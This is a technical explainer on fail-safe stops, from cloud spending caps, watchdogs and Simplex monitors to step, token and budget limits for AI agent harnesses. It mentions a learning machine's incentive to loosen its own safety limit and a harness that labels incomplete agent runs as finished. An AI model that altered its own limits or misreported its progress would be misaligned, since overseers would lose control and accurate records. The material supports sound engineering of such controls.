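An engineer who has set every technical cap may still want a limit on the bill. Cloud companies have long offered budgets, but most of these only send alerts. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023) points out that an AWS budget did not stop anyone from using the service, whereas a spending limit would. It also lists objections to hard limits: a shop that reaches its limit goes offline, possibly on its busiest day, and the right figure is difficult to know in advance.

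Alerts can also come too late because billing data are delayed. The provider first records usage, then calculates the charges with any discounts and credits. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. The amount a customer can spend before an alert arrives is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by this delay.

The rate of spending can vary greatly. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* describes a company of three developers that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services. Over 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used the company's stolen access key to run up $82,314 in charges, mostly for AI models, an average of at least $1,700 an hour.

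| | Normal use | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per hour | $0.25 | $1,700 |
| Spending during a 12-hour delay | $3 | $20,400 |

The delay is harmless in normal use but can be very expensive when something goes wrong. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, another customer's post on Google's developer forum, describes automated traffic that ran overnight. At the average rate of about €4,150 an hour, the charges would have passed the customer's €80 alert in just over a minute. The alert came a few hours late, and by the time anyone reacted, the bill had reached about €28,000. It continued to rise as charges already incurred came through.

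#### Hard limits on spending

Google has since added a hard limit. In July, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced spending caps that pause AI services within minutes after spending reaches the limit. The caps are faster because they use estimated costs. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the estimates use list prices, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose the service when the real bill was $800.

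The customer still pays for any usage before the cap takes effect and for requests already in progress. Google therefore advises setting the cap slightly below the true limit. At $1,700 an hour, a five-minute delay costs about $140, so a customer who can't afford more than $1,000 might choose a cap of $850. The calculation is the same as for a pressure trip, but uses the rate of spending instead of the rate of pressure rise.

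The cap lifts automatically at the start of each month, even if no one has found the cause, so a thief who still had the key could spend another $850 in half an hour. If the customer lifts the cap by hand, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. Someone who lifts it on the 3rd to get a website working again may therefore have no protection for the rest of the month.

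AWS is also releasing a spending limit, so far only to some customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses the whole project, and deletes the data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. Optional controls can block new resources about seven days before the project is forecast to reach its limit, pause idle resources at about five days, and pause the most expensive ones at about four. These steps suit a bill that grows steadily, but someone with a stolen key could use up a month's allowance before any forecast changed.

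"Pausing" can also mean permanent deletion. If one of the most expensive resources is a customised AI model running on reserved capacity, the only way to stop the charges is to delete the capacity and the model with it. The customer would then have to train the model again. Deletion is a poor safe state for a model that took weeks to build, so a customer with such a model should probably leave that control off.

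#### Checking before the work starts

A provider can avoid the delay altogether by checking the cost before it accepts the work. *Amazon Braket Introduces Spending Limits for Quantum Processing Units*, by Trenev, Dwivedi and Mohammad, describes such a limit for AWS's quantum computers. When a customer submits a task, the service estimates its cost from the list price and the number of runs requested. It rejects the task if the estimate exceeds the remaining limit, and otherwise deducts the estimate from that limit. If the task completes fewer runs than requested, the service returns the difference to the limit.

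Deducting the money in advance also prevents two tasks from using the same funds. Suppose $100 remains and a customer submits two $60 tasks at almost the same moment. A service that only checked past spending would calculate that $100 remained both times and accept both. Braket would accept the first, leaving $40, and reject the second.

However, the service may reject work the customer could have afforded. If the first task completes only half its runs, it returns $30, leaving $70, which would have covered the second task. The method also needs a maximum price before the work begins. That is easy to calculate for a fixed number of runs on a quantum computer, but not for a web server with unpredictable traffic. For the web server, a cap based on fast estimates is more practical.

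## Making the stop work when the system fails

A limit protects nothing if the fault that makes it necessary also disables it. For example, the thermostat in an industrial water heater switches the heating element on and off to keep the water at 60°C. If the thermostat's contacts weld together, the element stays on and the water eventually boils. Engineers therefore add a separate cut-out that disconnects the element at, say, 85°C. Four design rules help it work when the thermostat doesn't:

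- The check is independent of the process it stops. The cut-out has its own sensor and switch. If it shared the thermostat's sensor, a loose sensor that read 20°C would keep the element on and also stop the cut-out from acting.
- The check sits at the last point before the effect. The cut-out breaks the supply to the element itself. A signal telling the thermostat to switch off would do nothing to welded contacts.
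- Loss of power or signal causes a stop. The cut-out's switch needs a current through the sensor circuit to stay closed, so a broken wire turns the heating off. If the switch needed current to open, nobody would notice the broken wire until the water overheated.
- The process cannot alter its own limits. Software that learns when people use hot water may choose any temperature up to 60°C, but it has no connection to the 85°C setting.

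The extra sensor and switch cost money, and a broken wire can leave a building without hot water when the heater itself is fine. The rule about lost signals reduces missed stops but causes more spurious ones. That tradeoff suits a water heater but would be dangerous for an aircraft's flight controls, which have to keep working after a fault.

### Limits the machine cannot change

The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes versions of these rules law. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning.

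Suppose a robot arm learns to pack castings, and its software scores each way of moving by castings packed per hour. A safety limit that slows the arm near people lowers the score. If training could change the limit, it would tend to raise the limit, even though nobody had asked for that. Operators with a target to meet have a similar incentive, especially if the limit often stops the arm for no good reason.

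The ban covers only dangerous changes, so the arm may still learn a better grip or a shorter path. But a machine whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The movement space is fairly easy to enforce, because a position limit or a solid barrier can keep the arm inside its cell. The task is harder to enforce, because no simple sensor can detect that an arm meant to pack castings is doing something else with them.

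Section 1.2.1 also requires records that regulators can request. The machine must be able to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. If its behaviour evolves, it must also keep data on its software's safety decisions for a year. An investigator could use these records to check whether a limit had changed before an accident.

Section 1.2.6 covers failures of the power supply or network connection. A protective device must remain fully effective or give a stop command, so a light curtain that loses power has to stop the press it guards. The machine must not start unexpectedly when power returns. It also must not drop what it is holding, so a robot whose suction gripper lets go of a casting in a power cut would probably not comply.

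### Lost signals and watchdogs

A driver who operates a machine by radio can't stop it if the link fails, so the machine has to stop itself when it loses the signal. Section 3.3.3 of the Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically and immediately if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. It must do the same if the driver loses control, or if it receives a stop signal or detects a fault in a safety-related part. Similarly, a machine that the driver walks beside may move only while the driver keeps operating the control, so letting go stops it.

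The Regulation doesn't say how long the silence may last. Suppose a remote-controlled dumper drives at 5 metres per second and receives a signal ten times a second. If the radio link loses one signal in a hundred at random, the choice looks like this for a dumper that runs day and night:

| Stop after silence of | Distance before braking begins | Spurious stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 1.0 m | About 86 a day |
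| 0.3 seconds | 1.5 m | About 6 a week |
| 0.4 seconds | 2.0 m | One every 4 months |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.5 m | One every 32 years |

Half a second seems the best choice, if the site has room for the extra distance. Lost signals tend to come in groups, for instance when the dumper passes behind a steel building, so the real rate of spurious stops would be higher, and the manufacturer would need to measure it on site.

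A stop triggered by a false alarm can be expensive. In May 2017, four minutes into the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, ground controllers lost contact with the rocket and a safety officer ended the flight. O'Callaghan reports in *Aerospace America* that the company later traced the loss of contact to a programming error in equipment on the ground. The officer could not have known this at the time, and without tracking could not tell where the rocket was heading.

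#### How a watchdog works

A watchdog applies the same idea inside a single machine. For a program that controls a motor, it might work like this:

1. A separate timer counts down from 50 milliseconds.
2. The program resets the timer whenever it completes a cycle, normally every 10 milliseconds.
3. If the program hangs, the resets cease and the timer reaches zero.
4. The timer cuts the power to the motor, or restarts the program.

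The timer needs its own clock, because a fault in a shared clock could freeze both the program and the countdown. If a background routine resets the timer, it may keep doing so while the main program is stuck. It is safer to have each essential task, such as reading the sensors or updating the motor, record that it has finished, and to reset the timer only when all of them have.

A program can also get stuck in a short loop that happens to contain the reset instruction. Some watchdogs catch this by treating a reset that arrives too early as a fault. But no watchdog of this kind checks whether the program's output is correct, so a program that calculates the wrong motor speed but resets the watchdog on schedule will never trigger it.

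### A simple controller that can take over

A complex program's output is difficult to check, because a second program able to judge every decision might be just as complex and error-prone. Control engineers often use a simpler arrangement called a Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system, and a monitor decides when to switch to a much simpler controller that engineers can test thoroughly.

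Suppose a learning program chooses the speed and route of a driverless warehouse truck. The simple controller can only brake in a straight line, slowing the truck by 2 metres per second every second. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates whether the truck could continue for another tenth of a second and still brake in time. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the distance it needs is

0.1*v* + *v*²/4

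The truck needs 1.2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 4.4 metres from 4 metres per second. If the nearest obstacle is closer than the stopping distance at the current speed, the simple controller takes over and brakes. The monitor has to switch control while the simple controller can still prevent a collision, just as a pressure trip has to act before the pressure reaches the safety limit.

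The engineers need to verify the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between them, but they don't need to prove that the learning program always drives well. This arrangement is also a practical way to keep a learning machine within its movement space, because the monitor can treat the boundary as an obstacle.

If the truck's monitor and learning program both rely on one camera, both will miss any obstacle the camera misses, so the monitor should have its own distance sensor. The truck needs a rule for returning control to the learning program, or it may lurch as the two controllers alternate. The monitor also needs a simple, safe action to take. Braking in a straight line works in a warehouse, but a car on a busy motorway may have no such option.

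### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a program kept filling customers' orders after they were complete. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, traced the causes back nine years in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

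Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. This goal test failed in several stages:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in the router's code. This disconnected it from Power Peg, but nobody retested the function, so nobody noticed.
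3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers. The software reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked the work.
4. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which had no working count to stop it.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

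A watchdog would not have helped, because the router never hung. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. A fail-safe version of Power Peg would have sent each order only if it had a current count showing that shares remained to be traded.

#### Why the other controls did not stop it

Knight had controls against mistaken orders, but most of them acted before orders reached the router, so they could not catch errors the router introduced. The router had a price limit, but it did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, such a check could have blocked every purchase beyond that number, whatever had gone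 wrong inside the router.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring tool displayed positions but not their limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources.

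An automatic limit would have acted very early. Knight's final positions totalled $6.65 billion, an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight might have needed a higher limit to allow for the account's ordinary use, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading after about 40 seconds.

Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault. A rule that kept the router offline until someone cleared the error would not have depended on staff reading the emails.

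During the incident, Knight's engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Reverting to an earlier version is often sensible, but the old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and new orders started it there too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading even if nobody understood the cause.

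Knight's earlier reviews had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The reviewers had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

### How often a stop fails

A well-placed stop can still be broken when someone needs it. A shut-off valve may stay open for years, and if it rusts in that position, nobody finds out until a technician tests it or the pressure rises. Engineers therefore calculate a protective system's average probability of failure on demand, which is the average chance that it will fail when needed.

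Let λ be the rate of dangerous hidden failures per hour, and *T* the number of hours between tests. The chance that the valve fails during one interval is about λ*T*. A failure happens halfway through the interval on average, so it stays hidden for about half of it. The average chance of finding the valve broken is therefore

λ*T*/2

as the 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2023), a guide from an industry group, explains. It ignores repair time and holds when λ*T* is small.

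If a valve has one dangerous hidden failure per million hours and is tested every year, or 8,760 hours, the average probability that it fails when needed is about 0.0044. With a test every three years, the probability is about 0.013. If the pressure becomes dangerous once every ten years, the valve would fail to stop it about once in 2,300 years with yearly tests, and about once in 760 years with tests every three years.

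The international standard IEC 61508 groups such figures into safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the ranges for systems that act only on demand:

| Safety integrity level | Average chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The valve is in level 2 if it is tested every year, but drops to level 1 if it is tested every three years. These ratings are uncertain because failure rates for similar components often vary by a factor of three in either direction, depending on where they are used. If the true rate is three per million hours, the valve is in level 1 even with yearly tests. Operators therefore need to compare the assumed rate with the failures they find.

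The calculation also suits hardware better than software. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* models software as having the same chance of failure at every demand throughout its service life. Software doesn't wear out, and an error may be present from the day it is installed. A yearly test that repeats the same inputs will get the same result each time, and testing more often won't change that.

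#### Adding a second channel

Suppose the engineer adds a second valve, and either valve alone can stop the flow. If the valves fail independently and technicians test both on the same day, the average probability that both are broken is (λ*T*)²/3, or 0.000026. This is slightly higher than the square of 0.0044, which is about 0.00002, because both valves are most likely to be broken towards the end of the same interval.

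This would put the pair in level 4, but some causes can disable both valves at once. The same dirt may block them, the same flood may reach them, or a technician may make the same mistake on both. If β is the share of failures with a common cause, the formula becomes

((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2

With β at 10%, independent failures contribute about 0.00002 and common causes about 0.00044. The total is 0.00046, which is level 3, and common causes account for 95% of it. This determines which improvements are worth making:

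| Change to the pair of valves | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00046 |
| Add a third valve of the same kind | 0.00044 |
| Halve the share of common causes to 5% | 0.00024 |
| Test the valves six months apart, each still once a year | 0.00023 |
| Test both valves every six months | 0.00022 |

A third valve brings almost no benefit, because whatever disables the first two will probably disable it too. A valve of a different design, in a different place, would help more by reducing the common causes of failure. Testing the valves six months apart halves the contribution from common causes without adding routine tests. This works only if technicians who find a fault in one valve immediately test the other.

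A second computer running the same program on the same inputs protects against hardware faults but hardly at all against bugs, because both computers will hit the same bug at the same time.

### Two out of three

If either of two sensors can stop a process, a false reading from either causes a spurious stop. Requiring both to signal a stop prevents most spurious stops, but then one broken sensor can prevent a necessary stop. Many plants use three sensors and stop when any two signal a stop, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a spurious stop nor prevent a necessary one.

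The figures below use the failure rate and yearly tests from the valve example, with 10% of failures due to common causes. The other assumptions are that each sensor gives one false alarm every ten years and that technicians repair it within a day.

| Arrangement | Chance of a missed stop | One spurious stop about every |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 | 10 years |
| Two, either can stop the process | 0.00046 | 5 years |
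| Two, both must agree | 0.0083 | 100 years |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.00050 | 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting prevents missed stops nearly as well as the better pair and causes far fewer spurious stops. The chance of a missed stop is slightly higher because any of three pairs can fail. In its worked example, the 61508 Association also raises the share of common-cause failures from 10% to 15% for this arrangement. Here that would increase the chance of a missed stop to 0.0007, which is still in level 3.

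Common causes also produce nearly all the remaining spurious stops. If failures were independent, two false alarms would coincide about once in 6,000 years. When 10% of failures have a common cause, an event such as a lightning strike triggers two or more sensors together about once a century.

When two sensors disagree, a computer can't tell from the readings alone which is wrong. The redesigned MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX can switch off in that case, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A system that must keep running can use a third sensor to identify the faulty one, provided the other two haven't failed in the same way.

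### Testing the whole stop

A stop usually has three parts, all of which must work: sensors that detect the problem, logic that decides what to do, and equipment that carries it out. The 61508 Association's example is a pressure protection system with three sensors, of which two must agree, and two shut-off valves, either of which is enough. The first column of figures applies if a yearly test finds every hidden failure. The second applies if the test finds 90% of hidden failures in the sensors, 98% in the logic and 85% in the valves.

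| Part | Perfect yearly test | Imperfect yearly test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 0.00034 | 0.00068 |
| Logic | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |
| Valves | 0.00105 | 0.00271 |
| Total | 0.0014 | 0.0034 |

The valves account for at least three-quarters of the risk, so perfect sensors and logic would lower the first total only to 0.00105. In the example's valve test, technicians time the valve as it closes and inspect it, but don't check for internal leaks, which make up 15% of valve failures. A valve can therefore pass the test every year and still let gas through when it should be shut.

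Failures that the test can't reveal stay hidden until someone replaces or fully overhauls the equipment. In the earlier single-valve example, suppose the yearly test finds 85% of failures and the rest stay hidden until the valve is ten years old. The average chance of failure then rises from 0.0044 to 0.0103, and the valve drops from level 2 to level 1. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, says people often misunderstand or overlook this part of the calculation.

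#### Starship, April 2023

On SpaceX's first full Starship flight, the last step in stopping the rocket failed after every earlier step had worked. Large rockets carry explosives that break them up if they leave their planned path, so they can't reach a populated area intact. On Starship, an onboard system decides when to fire them. A person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, according to a NASA official whom O'Callaghan interviewed, and an automatic system takes milliseconds.

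On 20 April 2023 SpaceX's Starship rocket lost steering, left its planned path and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. The onboard system issued the destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay" (FAA, 2023). SpaceX said in a statement, which Tesla Oracle reproduced, that all the detonators had fired as expected and that the rocket broke up 237.474 seconds after engine ignition.

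Neither the FAA nor SpaceX's statement gave the length of the delay. *Starship after the dust settles* (Foust, 2023) reports that the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, put it at about 40 seconds, which would place the command roughly 197 seconds after ignition. Automating the decision had saved a few seconds, but the explosives then took about ten times that long to break up the rocket, if they caused the break-up at all. Musk said that the air lower in the atmosphere had probably helped to destroy it.

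The rocket was over the sea, and nobody was hurt. But an intact rocket moving at 500 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 40 seconds, so a safety zone sized for near-instant destruction could be much too small.

Musk said the rocket needed more detonation cord to break open its tanks. SpaceX said it had enhanced the system and tested it again to show that it was fit for use. The FAA's list of 63 corrective actions included further analysis and testing of the system.

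A company can test a rocket's destruct charges by firing them against a full-size section of tank, with the same wall thickness and pressure as in flight, and measuring how long the tank takes to rupture. Software is easier to test in full. To test the stop on a trading router, engineers can connect the router to a simulated exchange, order it to stop while it is busy, and count the orders that still arrive. A log entry showing that the router received the command is not enough, because Starship's detonators also fired as expected, yet the rocket broke up late.

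## Step limits and budgets for AI agents

A reliable stop is independent of the process it ends. Most AI agents start without one, because the model that does the work also decides when the work is finished. Any independent limit has to come from the harness, usually as a cap on steps, tokens, time or money.

### How a run normally ends

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks, the software kits from which developers build harnesses. They asked what each framework checks before it continues or ends a run. In 13 of them it is a signal that the model generates, in one of the forms in the first four rows:

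| What ends the run | Frameworks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model replies without requesting a tool | 6 | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK |
| The model calls a special "finished" tool | 3 | smolagents, Google ADK |
| The model writes a fixed marker in its reply | 2 | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| The model decides, but the documentation doesn't say how | 2 | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| The framework's own code decides | 3 | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify |
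| The documentation gives no rule for normal completion | 1 | CrewAI |

Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks to cover the field, not at random, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

Agents can send some of these signals by accident. CAMEL ends the run if a certain message contains the marker anywhere, so a message that only quotes the marker would apparently end it too. If a run ends as soon as the model requests no tool, a passing comment ends it. When Wang and colleagues tried this rule in 12 scenarios, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted, which handed control to a user who had nothing to add. A "finished" tool is harder to trigger by accident, though a model that misjudges its progress can still call it too early.

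A tool's result can also end a turn. Pipecat, which runs voice agents, does not call the model again after a tool returns an empty result. If a caller asks about tomorrow's appointments and the calendar correctly returns none, the agent might say nothing.

In Dify, a loop can instead end when a condition set by the developer becomes true, such as "all the tests pass". This doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but someone has to write a condition for each task, which is probably why most frameworks let the model decide when to stop.

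### The step cap

The model's signal may never come, so the usual backstop is a cap on steps, where a step is one pass through the agent's loop. Wang and colleagues found these defaults in documentation and source code in August and September 2026:

| Software | Default cap |
|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework | 5 |
| Home Assistant, for home automation | 10 |
| Vercel AI SDK, for web applications | 20 |
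| OpenHands, for coding | 500 |

Docker's agent software caps the money, tokens or working time a run uses only if the developer asks for it, according to Docker's *Budget*.

The hundredfold range in the table is understandable, since switching on the lights takes a step or two and a large change to a codebase can take hundreds. But a framework's cap of 20 will often stop a coding agent unnecessarily, and a cap of 500 gives little protection to an agent that normally needs six steps. Developers can also easily look up the wrong figure. Semantic Kernel's general class for stopping rules lists 99, but the version developers normally use has a default of 5.

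Developers can choose a better step cap the way they would choose a timeout, by measuring successful runs. If 99% of those runs finish within 60 steps, a cap of 80 will rarely stop a run that would have succeeded. The measurement should leave out failed runs, because agents that looped until they reached the old cap would make a high cap look necessary.

### Why doubling the steps can quadruple the cost

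A step cap limits cost only loosely, because later steps cost more than earlier ones. At each step, the harness sends the model the whole transcript so far. If each step adds *a* tokens, the first step reads *a* tokens, the second 2*a* and the *n*th *na*. The total is

*a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

The table below assumes 2,000 tokens per step and a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens read. Many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, an arrangement called caching. The last column assumes re-read tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

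| Steps | Transcript at the end | Total tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 110,000 | $0.22 | $0.06 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 2.55 million | $5.10 | $0.69 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 10.1 million | $20.20 | $2.38 |

Going from 50 steps to 100 quadruples the tokens. Caching makes the bill much smaller, but it still more than triples.

A large result also adds more tokens the earlier it arrives. If the agent opens a 50,000-token log file at step 1 of a 50-step run, the model reprocesses it 49 times, which adds 2.45 million tokens and nearly doubles the total. Opening the same file at step 45 adds only 250,000.

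At 500 steps, the formula gives about 250 million tokens, but few harnesses would let a transcript grow that long. If the harness condenses the transcript to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000, the total is about 52 million, plus the tokens used for condensing. After the first condensing, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of additional steps.

A token cap deals with all this directly, provided the person setting it knows which tokens it counts. Docker's cap counts every token the model reads or writes during the run, and condensing the transcript does not reset the count. Someone who expects 50 steps of 2,000 tokens might set the cap at 100,000, but the agent in the table would pass that by its tenth step, when its transcript was only 20,000 tokens long. Docker's cap is named `max_tokens`, and its documentation warns that model settings use the same name for the maximum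 length of a single reply.

### Time, money and calls to each tool

A time cap stops an agent that is slow or stuck, but it has to measure the right time. Docker counts only the time agents spend working, so that a two-minute limit doesn't run out while the user is away. Eight agents working in parallel for two minutes therefore use 16 minutes of the budget.

Docker checks its limits between turns, so a time cap will not interrupt a command that has already started. A command that hangs will hang the whole run, so the harness needs a separate timeout on each tool call. Time caps also do little to limit fast spending, since an agent can spend a lot in ten minutes.

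A money cap limits spending, which is usually what the owner cares about most. A run can exceed this cap too if the system checks it only between turns. Suppose a run has spent $4.99 of a $5 budget, and the next call will read 200,000 tokens at $2 per million and write up to 8,000 at $10 per million. That call could cost up to $0.48, bringing the total to $5.47.

The harness could prevent this by calculating the maximum price of each call beforehand, using the length of the text it is about to send and a limit on the length of the reply. If less than $0.48 remains, it doesn't make the call. Amazon's quantum computing service makes the same check before it accepts a task. Docker instead recommends leaving some headroom, which is adequate when one more turn costs pennies.

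The more serious gap is that the cap misses some spending. Docker's cap counts only model responses that it can price, so a model with no listed price adds nothing to the total, although the software displays a warning. The total also excludes what the agent buys with its tools, so an agent can stay within a $5 budget for model use while spending thousands of dollars on servers.

Caps on individual tools help limit what an agent can do. An agent that answers customers might have unlimited file reads, 30 web searches, three emails and no refunds without approval. But counting calls works only if each call does a limited amount. One shell command can contain a loop that sends 10,000 requests, so counting it as a single call limits very little. Such a tool needs limits on what its commands can reach, such as a network rule that blocks the requests.

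### Repeated and unproductive actions

The caps described so far let a stuck agent run until it reaches its limit. A harness can stop it sooner by checking for repetition. OpenHands has a separate detector that marks a run as stuck if it is looping or can't proceed.

The simplest loop detector compares each tool call with the previous ones and stops the run after, say, four identical calls with identical results. This catches an agent that keeps opening a file that doesn't exist, but misses one that changes one word of a search each time or alternates between two edits that undo each other. It also wrongly stops an agent that needs to repeat a call, such as one that checks every minute whether a long build has finished.

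Measuring results works better than comparing actions. A coding agent's harness could stop the run if the number of failing tests has not fallen for 15 steps. That would catch an agent that keeps alternating between the same edits, but it could also stop one halfway through replacing a library, when more tests fail before they all pass. Counting consecutive failures of one tool is cruder but needs no measure of progress. For example, an agent could abandon a data source after several useless results in a row.

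#### The accounting agent

A failure count would probably have prevented the more expensive of two incidents from 2026. Google's security company Mandiant published the case in its report on AI and security, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells it:

1. A financial services company gave an agent the job of resolving anomalies in its accounts, with permission to read and change its billing databases.
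2. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed.
3. It tried to correct the record again and again, and each attempt made more paid calls to other services.
4. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, which cost about $50,000, and it disrupted live transactions.

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that nobody had attacked. It kept working on its task, and its design had no rule for when to give up.

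The calls cost about $3.33 each on average, or more than $830 a minute in total. At those rates, different limits would have acted at very different points:

| Limit | Approximate cost before it acts |
|---|---|
| Five failed attempts at one record, with four calls each | $67 |
| 200 calls | $670 |
| A $1,000 budget, checked before each call | $1,000 |
| A cloud spending cap that takes five minutes to act | At least $4,200 |
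| One hour of running time | $50,000 |

The number of calls per attempt is a guess, but even at 40 calls per attempt, the cost under the first limit would have stayed below $700. That limit is also the only one in the table triggered by something going wrong. When it is reached, the agent can usefully set the record aside for an accountant and move on to the next one.

Churchill also recommends limiting the rate of calls. At ten a minute, the calls would have cost $2,000 in an hour, which is still a lot for one bad record, but someone would have had time to notice.

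An ordinary step cap might not have stopped the agent. It made more than four calls a second, which suggests that many were running at once. If each attempt started a new run with its own count, every run could have stayed under its cap. To prevent this, the cap has to count steps across the whole task.

None of these limits would have protected the accounts, because a single wrong change can disrupt a transaction. To protect them, the company could have let the agent propose corrections but not make them.

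### Budgets for helper agents

When an agent can start other agents, a run can spend more than any one agent's cap. For example, if a parent agent with a $5 cap starts eight helpers, each with its own $5 cap, the run can spend $45 without any agent exceeding its limit. If each helper can start eight more agents, each also with a $5 cap, the maximum is $365.

AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* recommends that a parent pass its remaining budget to its helpers. This works for one helper at a time. With several at once, the result depends on how the parent passes it on. If the parent has spent $1 before it starts the eight helpers, the possibilities are:

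| What each helper gets | Most the run can spend |
|---|---|
| Its own $5 cap | $45 |
| A copy of the remaining $4 | $37 |
| An equal share of the remaining $4, or $0.50 | $5 |
| Access to one pool with the parent | $5, plus any calls in progress |

The $37 in the second row includes the parent's own $5, because nothing charges the helpers' spending to the parent.

Splitting a budget equally among helpers is safe but wasteful. A helper with a hard problem stops at $0.50 while others finish with money left over, and the parent has nothing left to read and combine their reports. A shared pool avoids this waste. In Docker's software, agents that name the same budget share its money, which, according to the documentation, keeps separate caps from multiplying.

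One looping helper can spend the entire pool. A $1 cap on each helper would limit the loss, but in Docker's software the first budget to run out stops the whole run, so a helper that reached its cap would also end the work of the other seven. A harness that stopped only the looping helper would be more useful here.

AWS suggests that a parent agent in its Strands software can include the remaining budget in the helper agent's instructions. A model given its budget may plan better, but it can still ignore or miscount it, so the harness has to enforce the same figure.

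### What happens at the cap

If the harness simply ends the loop at step 80, the user may get nothing for the money spent. Other ways to finish are better, and the right one depends on the task.

For a research question, the harness can prompt the model for its best answer so far. LiveKit, another framework for voice agents, does this by removing the model's tools at the step limit, so it can only reply in words. The harness needs to reserve some budget for this final reply. At the end of the 100-step run in the earlier table, the model would have to reread about 200,000 tokens, which costs up to $0.40, so a harness with a $5 cap might stop the research at $4.50. The answer should list what the agent did not get to check, or readers will assume it is complete.

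A half-built program is more useful if it is saved as a checkpoint, which includes the files, the transcript and the remaining budget. AWS recommends that long tasks also pause at set points, such as after planning and after gathering information. At each pause, a person or a program decides whether to continue, change the task or end it, and the agent can resume without repeating earlier work.

Handing over to a person makes sense when more attempts by the agent would be pointless, as with the corrupted accounting record. The person needs a short summary of what failed and what the agent has already changed.

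Whichever method the harness uses, resuming should not restore the full allowance without telling the user. A Docker budget covers a whole session and does not reset with each message. A run that exceeds it can't continue until someone edits the settings, whereas a run that reaches the step limit can continue as soon as the user accepts the software's offer. This is convenient, but the next 50 steps can cost far more than the last 50. In the earlier example, steps 51 to 100 read 7.55 million tokens, three times as many as the first 50. The software should at least show the likely price before users click "continue", since some will do so out of habit.

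#### Recording the stop

When a limit ends a run, the record should show it. Docker's software gives the reason as `budget_exceeded` and lists the limit, the amount used and the setting that would raise the limit. In automated tests, it reports this separately from whether the agent passed, which is sensible because an agent may have fixed the bug just before it ran out of money.

If the model sends text without requesting a tool, OpenHands marks the run as finished, a status it defines as having completed the task. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that stops requesting tools partway through a task therefore gets the same label as one that succeeded, even though OpenHands has a separate label for stuck runs.

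Such labels can distort the figures a company uses to judge its agents. If 70 of 100 runs succeed, 20 reach a cap and 10 stop producing output, a report that counts every run without an error as a success will show 100%. Churchill's company, Workloft, requires every job to be labelled shipped, blocked or killed when it ends.

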